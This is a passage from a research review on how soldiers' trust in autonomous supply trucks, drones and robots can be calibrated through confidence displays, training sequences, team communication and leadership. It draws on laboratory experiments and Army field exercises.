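In their own house searches, some of the drone's advice included a figure, such as "70% certainty" that the way ahead was clear. Both civilian and military participants trusted the drone more when it gave such figures. But participants couldn't tell whether 70 per cent was accurate, because the researchers had scripted the figures and gave only three pieces of advice in each building. Participants may have trusted the drone more because the figures seemed precise. Engineers can check a truck's confidence display against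 its logs. About nine in ten of the runs for which it shows 90 per cent should succeed.

Confidence calculated before departure can also become outdated. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a method that recalculates confidence when the robot's situation differs enough from what the robot predicted. For example, if a truck slips on ground it had classed as firm, the display could change before the truck gets stuck. The method improved performance on a simulated delivery task, but its developers had not yet tested it with operators. It also can't account for errors the vehicle doesn't detect, so a truck heading for an undetected obstacle might still show high confidence.

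### The cost of restoring trust too slowly

Restoring trust quickly may be worthwhile even when the message contains little information, because a crew that keeps using its truck avoids the hot stove effect. Wadley reports Esterwood's similar concern that a robot may improve after a mistake without people ever finding out. Webb and colleagues suggest that, during a mission, a team may need only enough trust to keep working together, and that stopping at this level also reduces the risk of overtrust.

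In the earlier example of a crew that stops using a truck when trust falls below 0.50, a first failure lowered trust to 0.46. An apology that raised it to 0.51 would keep the truck in use. If the truck completes 90 per cent of its runs, the crew's trust will probably then rise to match its reliability. If it completes only 40 per cent, it has an 84 per cent chance of failing at least once in the next two runs, so the crew would soon learn that the apology had been misleading. An apology without information can therefore improve calibration in the long run, provided that the crew keeps watching and another failure would do little harm. This does not apply after a near miss with a soldier, when another failure could do serious harm.

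A request for a limited trial could keep the truck in use without giving the crew false confidence. The message might read: "The cause of the stop is unknown. Two more runs on gravel with a driver aboard would help find it." Naderi and colleagues' robot also asked for a second chance. Most people were willing to give it one after a single failure, but the robot gave them no reason to expect a different result.

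## What can training change?

Training can teach soldiers how to operate a vehicle and where it is likely to fail, or let them experience failures safely. One course can do all three, but the three have different effects. In experiments, some training has kept operators' trust steady without improving their performance, while other training has improved performance without raising trust.

### Learning to operate the vehicle

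A vehicle that drives itself still needs a skilled operator. Bainbridge (1983) argued that someone who has to take over an industrial process needs to be more skilled than average, because something has probably gone wrong with it. Similarly, a self-driving truck is most likely to need a human driver on the hardest part of its route, so a soldier who has practised manual driving only on dry gravel may have to take the wheel in deep mud.

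Operators must also learn to work with a machine while it is in control. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of training for this. Sixty people worked in pairs with a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground. One person planned the route and the other took the photographs. Both exchanged text messages with the drone's pilot. They believed the pilot was an AI system, but it was a person in another room following a script.

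Ten of the thirty teams received control training, which covered only the basic tasks. Another ten received coordination training, in which the pilot sent or requested essential information after 20 seconds instead of 60, to get its teammates into the habit of sharing information early. The last ten received calibration training. The researchers told them that the pilot was "still in development" and prone to mistakes, and that they would need to be persistent. When the pilot was slow to reply during practice, a researcher prompted them to resend their message.

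Each team then flew five 40-minute missions. The first had no planned failures, but the other four had two each. Sometimes the pilot made an error, such as flying towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. Sometimes equipment failed, for example when the photographer could no longer send messages to the pilot. The table compares the other two kinds of training with control training.

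| Measure | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No clear difference | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Trust: longer questionnaire | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Performance: overcoming the pilot's errors | Better (p = 0.024) | No clear difference |
| Performance: overcoming equipment faults | No clear difference | No clear difference |
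| Performance: photographing targets efficiently | Better (p = 0.007) | No clear difference |

By the end of Johnson and colleagues' drone experiment, teams with coordination training trusted the pilot less than teams with calibration training did (p = 0.049), yet only the coordination group overcame more of the pilot's errors than the control group did. Johnson and colleagues note that only the pilot could steer the drone, so participants could only keep working with it or give up. Better-calibrated trust is more useful to people who have more options. A truck's crew can take the wheel, so calibration training might improve their performance more, but this experiment didn't test that.

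Coordination training didn't help with equipment faults, perhaps because it rehearsed a single routine. These faults required people to improvise, for instance by sending a message through a different teammate. A convoy crew that has practised only normal handovers may be equally unprepared for a dead radio.

Knowing how to operate a vehicle doesn't keep an operator attentive. The operator in the Tempe crash had completed a three-week course and 73 trips along the route. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

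### Telling operators about a machine's limits

A warning is the easiest way to teach people where a machine fails. Johnson and colleagues intended their calibration training to lower expectations so that later failures would be less surprising. Trust held steady through eight failures, but the experiment did not measure how much trust the pilot deserved, so steady trust could mean either good calibration or a failure to learn from the errors. The researchers also took their first trust ratings after the trouble-free mission, when any initial caution could already have faded.

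Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether warnings calibrate trust or merely lower it. They asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system that checked pictures of skin lesions for signs of cancer. One group saw no example predictions before starting. Other groups saw confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's answer. Everyone then rated their trust in 15 predictions on sliders from 0 to 100.

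The warning did not lower trust. People who saw examples and the warning rated their trust about 6 points higher than people who saw no examples. They had received the most information of any group, which may have made the system seem better understood or its developers more honest. The warning itself may not have caused the increase, because their trust was not clearly different from that of the groups that saw examples without the warning.

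Whether the warning improved calibration depended on how calibration was measured. Ventura and colleagues compared trust ratings with six measures of the AI's performance, including its overall accuracy and its accuracy on the cases each person saw. Calibration differed significantly between the warned group and the group without examples on three of the six. An honest briefing about a truck's trouble with grass could likewise raise a crew's trust without making that trust much more accurate.

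Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the briefing, but their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The set of cases explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in trust ratings, and the briefing explained another 5.4 per cent. The difference was large (30.6 against 3.2 per cent) only when the researchers analysed the gap between trust and the AI's performance. The AI's performance varied between sets, so this gap would have varied even if everyone had given the same trust rating.

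The study also found no sign that people's calibration improved over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because the researchers didn't reveal the correct diagnoses. Recruits who watch a truck pass close to a ditch will also learn little unless someone tells them how close it came.

### Experiencing failures in training

Experiencing an automated aid's errors during training can help when a warning about them does not. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used the same kind of space-capsule simulation as Manzey's later experiments. In this simulation, an automated aid raises an alarm when something breaks and diagnoses the fault. They warned all 23 engineering students in their analysis that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For about half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. The students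 then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two more faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

| Behaviour after training | Warned only | Warned and shown missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

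Students who had seen the aid miss faults in training were much better at catching the first fault it missed afterwards than students who had only received a warning. The warned group caught up once it had experienced a missed fault. Learning from a first miss is harmless in a simulator, but for a truck's crew the missed obstacle could be a person.

The training did not make students less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by their group that found the opposite pattern. When the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training, students then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing. The two experiments suggest that people learn to guard against the kind of failure they have experienced. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training cover the possible failures of every automated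 function.

These results suggest that operators can lose trust in one function without losing trust in another. Students who lost confidence in the alarm did not start to doubt the diagnoses, although other experiments have found that distrust spreads between functions. The results also mean that training on a truck's most common fault is a poor substitute for training on its most dangerous one. Recruits who have seen only needless stops may learn to check the camera picture when the truck halts, but not to watch for obstacles when it keeps moving.

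Exposure to failures also has limits. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent people from wrongly following automated advice. About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. They needed to understand what they saw rather than check more. Some soldiers may similarly look at a camera picture of a ditch and still let the truck continue.

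Explaining a failure can change how people react to it. Two simulator experiments at Ulm University found that trust in an automated car recovers after a malfunction. In both, the car responded to a malfunction by pulling over and stopping safely. In the first experiment, all participants had already experienced this during practice, but without an explanation. In the second, half of the 47 participants experienced it during practice and learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors. The other half had neither this experience nor the explanation. The table gives average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, among participants whose car later malfunctioned.

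| Preparation | Before the malfunction | Just after | After more driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice without an explanation (first experiment, 16 people) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Neither (second experiment, 11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Practice with an explanation (second experiment, 12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust fell significantly after the malfunction in the first two groups but not in the third. The explanation may have prevented the drop, since practice alone did not, but the groups were small and the two experiments differed in other ways. Learning about the fault did not significantly reduce trust before the drive (5.19 with the explanation and practice, 5.33 without).

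Takeover requests, in which the car asked the driver to take control because it had reached a design limit, were less reassuring. The first request lowered trust briefly. A second, near the end of the first experiment, lowered it again, and trust had not recovered by the final rating soon afterwards. Recruits may therefore need to practise several takeovers. The researchers didn't measure whether drivers who knew about reflections watched the road more carefully near white lorries, as the explanation should ideally make them do.

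### A training sequence for a supply truck

Trainers can combine the findings into a four-step course for soldiers who will supervise a self-driving supply truck. Nobody has tested the whole course, and the evidence for its steps comes from civilians in simulators.

| Step | What recruits do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Easy runs | Supervise five runs on dry gravel by day and practise handovers and manual driving | Inference |
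| 2. Announced failures | Watch staged failures after hearing what will happen and why | Some evidence that it keeps trust steady, but not that it improves supervision |
| 3. Unannounced failures | Supervise runs with staged failures at unpredictable points | Evidence from the space-capsule simulation that it improves monitoring |
| 4. New terrain | Predict how the truck will perform in mud or at night, then find out | Inference |

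Recruits first learn the controls and see what normal driving looks like. They need this before they can recognise an abnormal stop or turn. The instructor should add some manual driving on difficult ground, for the reason Bainbridge gives.

In the second step, the instructor might begin by pointing to a stand of tall grass and explaining that the scanner will register it as solid. The truck stops, and the recruits look at the camera picture, confirm that the way is clear and drive through. Next, to show recruits that the truck can keep moving when the way is blocked, the instructor sets it to ignore a foam obstacle. The truck approaches the obstacle at walking pace, and the instructor has a remote brake.

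In the third step, recruits know that failures will happen but not when or which kind. Instructors have to stage the failures because dangerous ones are rare. If a truck misses an obstacle once in 500 runs, a recruit who supervises 40 runs has about an 8 per cent chance of seeing a miss. The step should include at least one needless stop, one missed obstacle and one departure from the route, since practice with one may not prepare recruits for the others.

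Feedback matters most for the failures that recruits overlook. Bahner and colleagues had students record every fault and told them after each training session how many they had detected. Without such feedback, a recruit who didn't notice that the truck had missed an obstacle would count the run as a success and trust the truck more.

Staged failures can also make recruits trust the truck too little. Suppose a truck completes 95 per cent of its normal runs, but instructors stage failures in 6 of 20 training runs and the other 14 succeed. In the Beta model, with starting totals of 60 good and 20 bad and the usual weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, a recruit who counts every run ends the course with a trust of 0.52. A recruit who leaves out the staged failures ends with 0.94, close to the truck's real reliability. Recruits should therefore use staged failures to learn how the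 truck fails, and its logs to learn how often it fails.

The fourth step tests whether recruits can adjust their trust to conditions they haven't encountered. Before the truck drives in mud, each recruit could estimate how many of its next ten runs it will finish, then compare the estimate with the result. According to *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), it is unresolved whether experience with one vehicle capability gives people accurate or misleading expectations of another. Until researchers know more, instructors shouldn't assume that good supervision on gravel will carry over to mud, and should keep the remote brake.

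Training can also become outdated. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that a robot may improve while its user's understanding of it is still based on the first sessions, or that its parts may wear out while the user grows more confident. A software update that changes how the truck detects obstacles would be a reason to repeat the second and third steps, and several months without a failure might be another. Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the same day as the training, so their study doesn't show how long the extra monitoring would last.

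### Whether successes or failures should come first

Although early successes protect recruits' trust, early failures may stop them from becoming complacent. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, a research review, notes that an obvious AI error can sometimes improve calibration over time, though errors can also sharply reduce trust.

The hot stove effect is less of a risk in a training course, because the instructor decides whether the truck runs again. A recruit who distrusts the truck after the first morning will still see it work that afternoon. Instructors can therefore show failures earlier than a unit would want to encounter them on real supply runs.

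A few successes before a failure should still reduce its effect on trust. In the Beta model, with the same starting totals and weights as before, a failure lowers trust by 0.19 after five successes and by 0.29 on the first run. That difference could matter if recruits later decide for themselves whether to use the truck.

One drawback of a long series of easy runs is that recruits may form a firm opinion of a truck within days, since students who watched a robot arm sort objects soon became confident about its reliability. An early failure, by contrast, made students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment check more carefully even after much of their trust had returned.

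This favours a short set of easy runs followed by announced failures, preferably on the same day. Five runs is a guess, since no experiment has compared different numbers. Announcing the first failure should help most with recruits who think a machine either works perfectly or is broken, because they learn in advance that a truck in good working order will stop for grass. The instructor should also tell recruits that the first runs are easy. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* cites evidence that low initial expectations cause less disappointment than exaggerated ones, and proposes that people experience a robot's limits in structured sessions before using it unsupervised. To find out which order works better, researchers would have to give two groups of recruits the same successes and failures in different sequences, then compare how well they supervise a truck weeks later.

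## What happens when whole units work with autonomous vehicles?

Soldiers who finish training join a unit in which most people have never operated the vehicle. Axios' *Inside the 82nd Airborne's machine-fueled fight* (2026) described a March 2026 exercise in Louisiana where a brigade of 3,000 paratroopers tried out four self-driving supply vehicles. Some soldiers loaded the vehicles or planned their routes, but most could only watch them go by or hear about them.

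Published accounts of such exercises mostly describe acceptance, a unit's willingness to use a vehicle. Acceptance can be high while calibration is poor. A unit may keep asking for a truck because it saves work, without knowing how often it fails in mud. A well-calibrated unit may also refuse a truck because it is unreliable.

### How one crew's experience reaches others

Suppose a truck stops for tall grass on Monday. The soldier who gets out to check learns that the truck works but can't recognise grass. Soldiers in the vehicle behind see only that it stopped, and may never learn whether the cause was grass, a flat tyre or a mine. By evening, someone in another platoon has heard that the truck "broke down". On Tuesday the commander orders everyone to drive by hand, and soldiers who know nothing about the stop learn that the commander doesn't trust the truck.

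The crew's opinion has now spread through observation, hearsay and a leader's example, but it has mostly lost the details that would help others calibrate their trust, such as the cause of the error and the kind of ground where it happened.

Several people at the Louisiana exercise told Axios that they hadn't seen one of the vehicles tip over yet. Bystanders are even less likely than a crew to notice an obstacle that a vehicle failed to detect, so a good reputation among them may mean only that the vehicle hasn't failed conspicuously.

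### A model of trust passing between teammates

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extended the Beta model to include what people hear from each other. TIP stands for "trust inference and propagation". The model distinguishes direct experience, which people get by working with a robot, from indirect experience, which they get from a teammate's report. It works as follows:

1. After working with a robot, a person adds to their running totals of good and bad experience, as in the original Beta model.
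2. A teammate who has worked with a different robot reports their trust in it as a number from 0 to 1.
3. The person compares this number with their own trust in that robot. If the teammate's trust is higher, the good total grows. If it is lower, the bad total grows.
4. The amount added is an indirect weight × the person's trust in the teammate × the difference between the two trust levels.

Suppose a soldier who has never used the truck starts with totals of 60 good and 20 bad, which gives a trust of 0.75. A friend whose truck has failed reports a trust of 0.40. If the soldier's trust in the friend is 0.80 and the indirect weight for bad news is 50, the bad total grows by 50 × 0.80 × 0.35 = 14, and the soldier's trust in the truck falls to 60/94, or 0.64. If the soldier's trust in the friend were only 0.20, trust in the truck would fall to 0.72. In the earlier example, experiencing the failure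 firsthand lowered trust to 0.46.

Good reports from other crews can also raise trust this way, which gives a crew a way out of the hot stove effect. The crew that parked its truck when its trust fell to 0.46 will learn nothing more from that truck. Suppose a neighbouring crew reports a trust of 0.90, the first crew's trust in its neighbours is 0.80, and the indirect weight for good news is 20. The first crew's trust rises to 0.49 after one report and 0.51 after a second, which is just above the level below which it stopped using the truck.

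To test the model, Guo and colleagues had 15 pairs of people search for threats in a simulation with two drones. In each of 15 sessions, the computer randomly assigned each person a drone. The person then checked ten locations, with three seconds at each to decide whether any of four camera views showed a threat. One drone was 90 per cent accurate and the other 60 per cent. After each session, participants rated the drone they had just used, sent this rating to their teammate, and then rated their teammate and the other drone. Bonuses depended on the pair's joint score, so neither person had much reason to mislead the other.

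| Model | Typical error, 90% accurate drone | Typical error, 60% accurate drone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct experience only | 0.085 | 0.107 |
| Direct and indirect experience (TIP) | 0.057 | 0.082 |

Including teammates' reports reduced the error by about a third for the better drone and a quarter for the worse one. Both improvements were statistically significant, but the comparison favoured TIP. It had two more adjustable numbers for each person and drone, and Guo and colleagues tested it on the same ratings they had used to fit it, not on new ones. Participants also rated the other drone immediately after receiving their teammate's score, which encouraged them to take it into account. Soldiers who hear a complaint in casual conversation may give it less attention.

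In a larger unit, the model could also count one failure several times, a problem that doesn't arise with two people in a laboratory. Suppose four soldiers are aboard the truck when it fails, and each tells the same friend. If all four report a trust of 0.40 and the friend trusts each of them at 0.80, the friend's trust in the truck falls from 0.75 to 0.64, then 0.58, 0.54 and 0.52. The friend ends up almost as distrustful as someone who was aboard, because the failure is counted four times. This couldn't happen in the drone experiment, because every report followed a new session.

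The reports also leave out how much experience they are based on. If a driver with 200 runs reports a trust of 0.75 to a new recruit whose trust is already 0.75, the recruit's totals don't change. The recruit should become more certain, because 200 runs now support what was only a hunch. A single number also can't show that the truck is excellent on gravel and poor in mud. Guo and colleagues assume that people report their trust truthfully, but a private may be less candid with a commander who is known to like the truck.

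Researchers have done little to resolve these problems. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) reports that very few studies have examined trust in teams of several people and several robots.

### What leaders can change

Leaders affect trust by what they say and by deciding who uses the vehicle. An article from Seton Hall University's Buccino Leadership Institute argues that when leaders show no interest in robots, their soldiers often see the robots as distractions or burdens. It recommends low-risk training, repeated exposure, planning for failures, and a consistent message that robots are part of the team. The article draws on earlier research and offers no new data on whether this advice works.

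The advice about messages could do harm if leaders follow it regardless of how well the robot performs. A commander who praises the truck every morning may raise the unit's trust in it, as an apology without information can, and soldiers may then trust it too much in mud. A more useful order would be "Let the truck drive itself on gravel. Drive by hand in mud until it has new tyres." Soldiers who have never used the truck would then learn where it fails, as well as their commander's opinion of it.

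If a commander orders crews to use the autonomy on every run, the logs will show constant reliance even if no soldier trusts it. But the order would also prevent the hot stove effect, in which crews avoid the autonomy after a bad experience and so never learn whether it is better than that experience suggested. That benefit could justify the order after a needless stop, but not after a near miss with a soldier.

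Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, took the opposite approach with other technology. In a press briefing, he recalled watching a squad leader radio a team leader about ten metres away, and concluded that the soldiers had become too dependent on technology (Wright, 2026, *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*). In later live-fire training, each unit did its first runs without digital maps and networks, and added them only afterwards. Bell said soldiers "still have to be able to fight without" technology (DefenseScoop, 2026, *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach*).

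A supply unit could do the same by having each crew drive a new route by hand before letting the truck drive it. This would preserve the manual skill that, as Bainbridge argued, people need when automation fails. It might also make soldiers more confident in their own driving. Under Lee and Moray's rule, they would then use the autonomy less, which would be an improvement only if the truck drove worse than they did.

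Bell also set different limits for different functions. The brigade's staff used AI tools to analyse missions and look for weaknesses in plans, but not to devise the plans, because Bell thought language models understood three-dimensional space poorly. Yet for one attack, the brigade sent two unmanned ground vehicles to use explosives to clear mines and wire before the infantry arrived. Good calibration requires this kind of distinction between functions, but Wright doesn't report whether the soldiers' own trust was measured against it.

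### Army units and their vehicles

The five field cases in the table differ in what soldiers used, for how long, and who described the results.

| Who took part | What they used | How long | Was trust measured? | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41st Transportation Company, Fort Polk | 60 leader-follower trucks | A year-long demonstration from September 2020 | No results reported | The company's commander, another officer and a programme developer |
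| A platoon at Fort Carson | Armed robotic combat vehicles | Gunnery and exercises in 2020 | Yes, by questionnaire | Army researchers |
| 3rd Brigade, 82nd Airborne Division | Four supply vehicles | An exercise in January 2026 and a month-long rotation that included March | No results reported | A sergeant major in the brigade, a retired colonel, the maker and the press |
| West Point cadets | A four-legged robot | Practice attacks during summer training | Yes, once, afterwards | Researchers who ran the robot |
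| 114 soldiers at six events | Drones, four-legged robots and planning software | From a few days to about a month | Yes, but results not yet published | Army researchers |

### Sixty trucks in one company

The 41st Transportation Company was the largest of these cases. Its 60 trucks form squads of ten. Leader-follower technology allowed one crewed truck to lead four others, so each squad could form two convoys and the company could form twelve. Assuming two soldiers per crewed truck, the company would need 24 soldiers at a time instead of the 120 needed to crew every truck.

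According to the U.S. Army account, the Army didn't intend to shrink truck companies. It wanted the soldiers freed from driving to guard convoys, rest and do other work, and to take over as crews when the trucks returned. So at any moment, up to four fifths of the usual drivers would have no direct contact with the moving trucks, though rotating the crews would give more of them a turn.

The company trained normally while an Army team collected data to help revise its manuals and training courses. According to the published account, the trucks could drive on any surface and in any conditions as if each had a full crew, but the account includes no failure counts or trust scores to support this. One of its three authors was responsible for developing the leader-follower requirement, and another commanded the company. The account describes how the Army planned to use the trucks, but not how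 much the drivers trusted them or how much they should have.

The Army planned to equip six companies this way, but in 2023 it told Breaking Defense that it was closing the programme and converting the trucks back to ordinary ones. It would instead look for commercial kits that could make existing military vehicles self-driving. Firms selected for the new competition would have to be able to convert up to six vehicles within a year, and 50 or more within 30 months.

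The closure was a change in how the Army acquired the technology. Distrust among soldiers isn't part of the reported explanation, and the closure isn't evidence of it, because the Army may keep or withdraw a vehicle regardless of whether soldiers trust it.

The change affects how useful the company's experience is. Drivers may expect the old faults from a system that handles grass well but fails at something else, as they might after a software update.

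### Low trust and manual work at Fort Carson

The clearest trust measurements come from a platoon that tested armed robots in Colorado in 2020. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) covers twelve soldiers. Eight operated the robots or fired the robots' weapons from inside modified armoured vehicles, and the other four crewed those vehicles. All twelve had practised in a simulator and then on the real vehicles.

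The soldiers rated how far they agreed with statements about the robots on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral.

| The robotic vehicle is... | Robot operators | Robot gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Capable of autonomy | 1.43 | 2.00 |

Every average was below neutral. The soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology despite substantial training. In reviews after the exercises, they raised concerns about safety and reliability. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the low trust came partly from the systems' novelty and perhaps from a lack of information when something went wrong.

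These ratings don't establish undertrust, because the robots were early prototypes with technical problems and low trust may have been well calibrated. The robots also drove more slowly in autonomous mode for safety, so a crew in a hurry had a reason to drive manually even if it trusted the autonomy completely.

The gunnery scores also can't show whether crews trusted the autonomous driving too little, because they measure how well crews found and hit targets, often working manually. Four crews each completed seven scored engagements, and reached the qualifying score of 70 out of 100 in 23 of those 28. The least experienced crew accounted for four of the five failures, mostly because it was slow to find and destroy targets. To judge the crews' trust, one would need to know how often the autonomous driving failed as well.

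One result may show that crew members influence each other's trust. The gunners considered the autonomous driving poor although they hadn't used it, and Brewer and colleagues think the operators may have influenced them. The ratings fit this explanation. The gunners rated the robot's intelligence, safety and trustworthiness much higher than the operators did, but they rated its autonomy, the one function they knew only from others, at 2.00, close to the operators' 1.43.

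However, the gunners worked alongside the operators and might have noticed the driving problems themselves. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking gunners to rate the autonomy before and after they talk to the operators.

More contact with the robots had no consistent effect on soldiers' opinions. The operators, who were responsible for the robots' driving, trusted them least. But the armoured vehicle crews, who had little to do with the robots, gave lower ratings than the robot crews on a separate questionnaire about using the robots and related equipment during gunnery. The armoured vehicle crews' averages were 2.15 and 2.66 out of 5, and the robot crews' were 2.97 and 3.34. With so few soldiers and such varied answers, either pattern could be due to chance.

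The researchers also looked for signs of trust in what crews said to each other. In transcripts of four gunnery runs, words such as "look" and "heard" made up about 6 to 8 per cent of the conversation in most runs, but only about 4 per cent in the lowest-scoring one. Brewer and colleagues suggest that counting such words could one day improve measures of trust and teamwork without interrupting the crew. However, the difference may simply arise because crews who spot more targets talk about them more.

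### Repeated use in the 82nd Airborne

The 3rd Brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division had a much better experience with the ULTRA, an off-road vehicle made by Overland AI that carries about 450 kilograms. *Autonomous Ground Vehicles and the Sustainment Problem* (Dibernardo and Rowland, 2026), written for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes the results and draws on two exercises. One was Panther Avalanche, held at Fort Bragg in January 2026 according to the caption of an Army photograph, *Panther Avalanche (Overland AI)* (Miller, 2026). The other was the rotation in Louisiana that Axios visited in March.

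After a parachute drop, soldiers normally drive around the landing area at night to collect bundles of supplies. With the ULTRAs, the time to distribute supplies there fell by 52 per cent, and in another case bundle recovery took 8 hours instead of 24. The four vehicles made more than fifty autonomous runs during the rotation, several longer than nine kilometres.

Dibernardo and Rowland credit repetition for the brigade's trust. As soldiers saw the vehicles complete simple tasks, the novelty faded and demand grew. The Beta model would predict this after a series of successes. But growing demand shows acceptance, and it could have causes other than greater trust. Soldiers who no longer have to collect cargo by hand at night might ask for the vehicle even if their trust in it hadn't changed.

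The figures don't show whether the brigade's trust was well calibrated, because the article gives no trust scores and doesn't report how often a vehicle failed or a soldier had to intervene. Even if all fifty runs had succeeded, the vehicles' true failure rate could still have been as high as about one run in 17. Each vehicle made only about 13 runs, and soldiers who saw only a few of them had even less evidence of how reliable the vehicles were. The 52 per cent cut measures speed, so it doesn't show how often the vehicles made dangerous errors.

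Dibernardo and Rowland acknowledge that the exercise did not establish how well the vehicles would perform in dense woods, mud or deep ruts. They regard these as questions for the Army to answer by using more of the vehicles. That could work if crews treat the first runs in mud as a test, but it would be riskier if they carried over the trust they had built on easier ground.

The most demanding run was an eight-kilometre delivery to a sniper team that had gone 36 hours without food. Soldiers sent a second ULTRA as a decoy. They relied on the vehicle when failure would have mattered, which is stronger evidence of trust than a demonstration on an empty field. But the alternative was to send people through ground where the opposing force was active, so a commander could sensibly choose the vehicle while expecting it to fail fairly often.

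Dibernardo and Rowland's positions affect how much weight to give their account. Dibernardo is the command sergeant major, the senior enlisted soldier, of the brigade's own support battalion. Rowland is a retired colonel. The article's biographical notes mention no connection between either man and Overland AI, but they don't give Rowland's current employer. Both men argue that the Army should buy many more autonomous vehicles. Oliverio (2026) reported in October, in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, that Rowland had made a similar case in September with another co-author.

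Overland AI has a direct financial interest. In August 2026, Boots, Bonk and colleagues (2026), in *Overland AI Is the First Ground Autonomy Company*, announced a $20 million production contract with the Marine Corps. In a press release about the Louisiana rotation, Overland AI (2026) said resupply took about 50 per cent less time and praised soldiers for finding new uses for the vehicles. A photograph in the release shows a company employee training a soldier to plan missions.

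The presence of company staff could have affected soldiers' trust. If the staff also prevented faults or fixed them quickly, the soldiers would have seen fewer failures than a unit working alone would see. Dibernardo and Rowland list software troubleshooting, maintenance and recovering broken vehicles among the problems the Army still has to solve.

A lieutenant colonel also told Axios that the vehicles had cut resupply on the drop zone by half. The three accounts agree, but they are not independent results, because they all concern the same brigade and may all repeat the same measurement.

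The brigade's commander told Axios that the vehicles were "legitimately getting where they need to go", and the Army's chief of staff came to watch. Senior officers' approval may have encouraged soldiers to try the vehicles. It may also have made them less willing to mention failures, though no one appears to have examined this.

In an earlier trial of the same vehicle in 2025, soldiers of the 173rd Airborne Brigade used the ULTRA to resupply mortar teams after practising with it, according to Army Times' *Paratroopers test autonomous vehicle with AI for mortar resupply* (2025). Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army tests Overland AI's ULTRA autonomous vehicle to enhance battlefield safety* reports that one of them, a private who had trained on it in Germany two months before, was at first unsure about AI but came to find the vehicle's abilities "amazing". His change of mind may have been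 justified, but testing whether it improved his calibration would require asking him where the vehicle was likely to fail and checking his answer.

### Cadets and a four-legged robot

Researchers at West Point measured trust directly, though with a robot that was only partly autonomous. They gave squads of cadets a four-legged Spot robot for a practice raid in an urban area and an attack from dense woods. The robot could avoid collisions and climb stairs, but a researcher steered it, following the cadets' spoken orders. Afterwards, 55 cadets rated their trust in the robot and their impressions of it. About two thirds had never worked with a military robot.

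Cadets tended to trust the robot more if they found it more likeable (r = 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), more intelligent (r = 0.36), or safer (r = 0.32). Trust was not significantly correlated with how humanlike or lifelike they found it.

How much cadets liked the robot accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their trust in it. They may have liked it because it did its job well, or trusted it because they liked it. If liking led to trust, a unit that grew fond of its truck could begin to overlook its faults.

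The study can't show whether the cadets' trust was calibrated. The robot's performance depended heavily on the researcher steering it, and the analysis compared trust with cadets' impressions, not with how often the robot succeeded. The researchers also kept the robot about two metres from people, so cadets judged its safety without being close to it.

Cadet leaders largely decided who gained experience with the robot. The cadet acting as platoon sergeant told the researchers which squad could use it, and some platoons left it out of their plans and kept it on standby. The same could happen with supply trucks if a sceptical platoon leader always assigns the truck elsewhere, so that the platoon's soldiers never get the experience that might change their minds.

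### Following soldiers through an exercise

Army researchers have also started to record how soldiers' trust changes during exercises. In 2023, the US Defense Department set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes work for the center with 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop war game to live firing. The machines included armed drones and four-legged robots, which involve much higher stakes than most supply runs.

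For one exercise, researchers stayed with soldiers for a month, starting before their training. They put audio recorders and body cameras on commanders and operators, and filmed them planning missions, carrying them out and discussing the results. Eleven members of one platoon rated their trust in a drone before training, after training, after platoon missions and after larger company missions. Repeating the ratings could show whether trust built in training lasts in the field, which the single ratings at West Point could not.

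At another event, 18 soldiers in three groups used a drone, with different levels of success. The event ended when all three drones had broken. A four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of six soldiers could finish a round of practice with it. Such breakdowns interrupt the research but let researchers study how soldiers respond to real failures. Mezzacappa and colleagues had not yet reported how trust changed.

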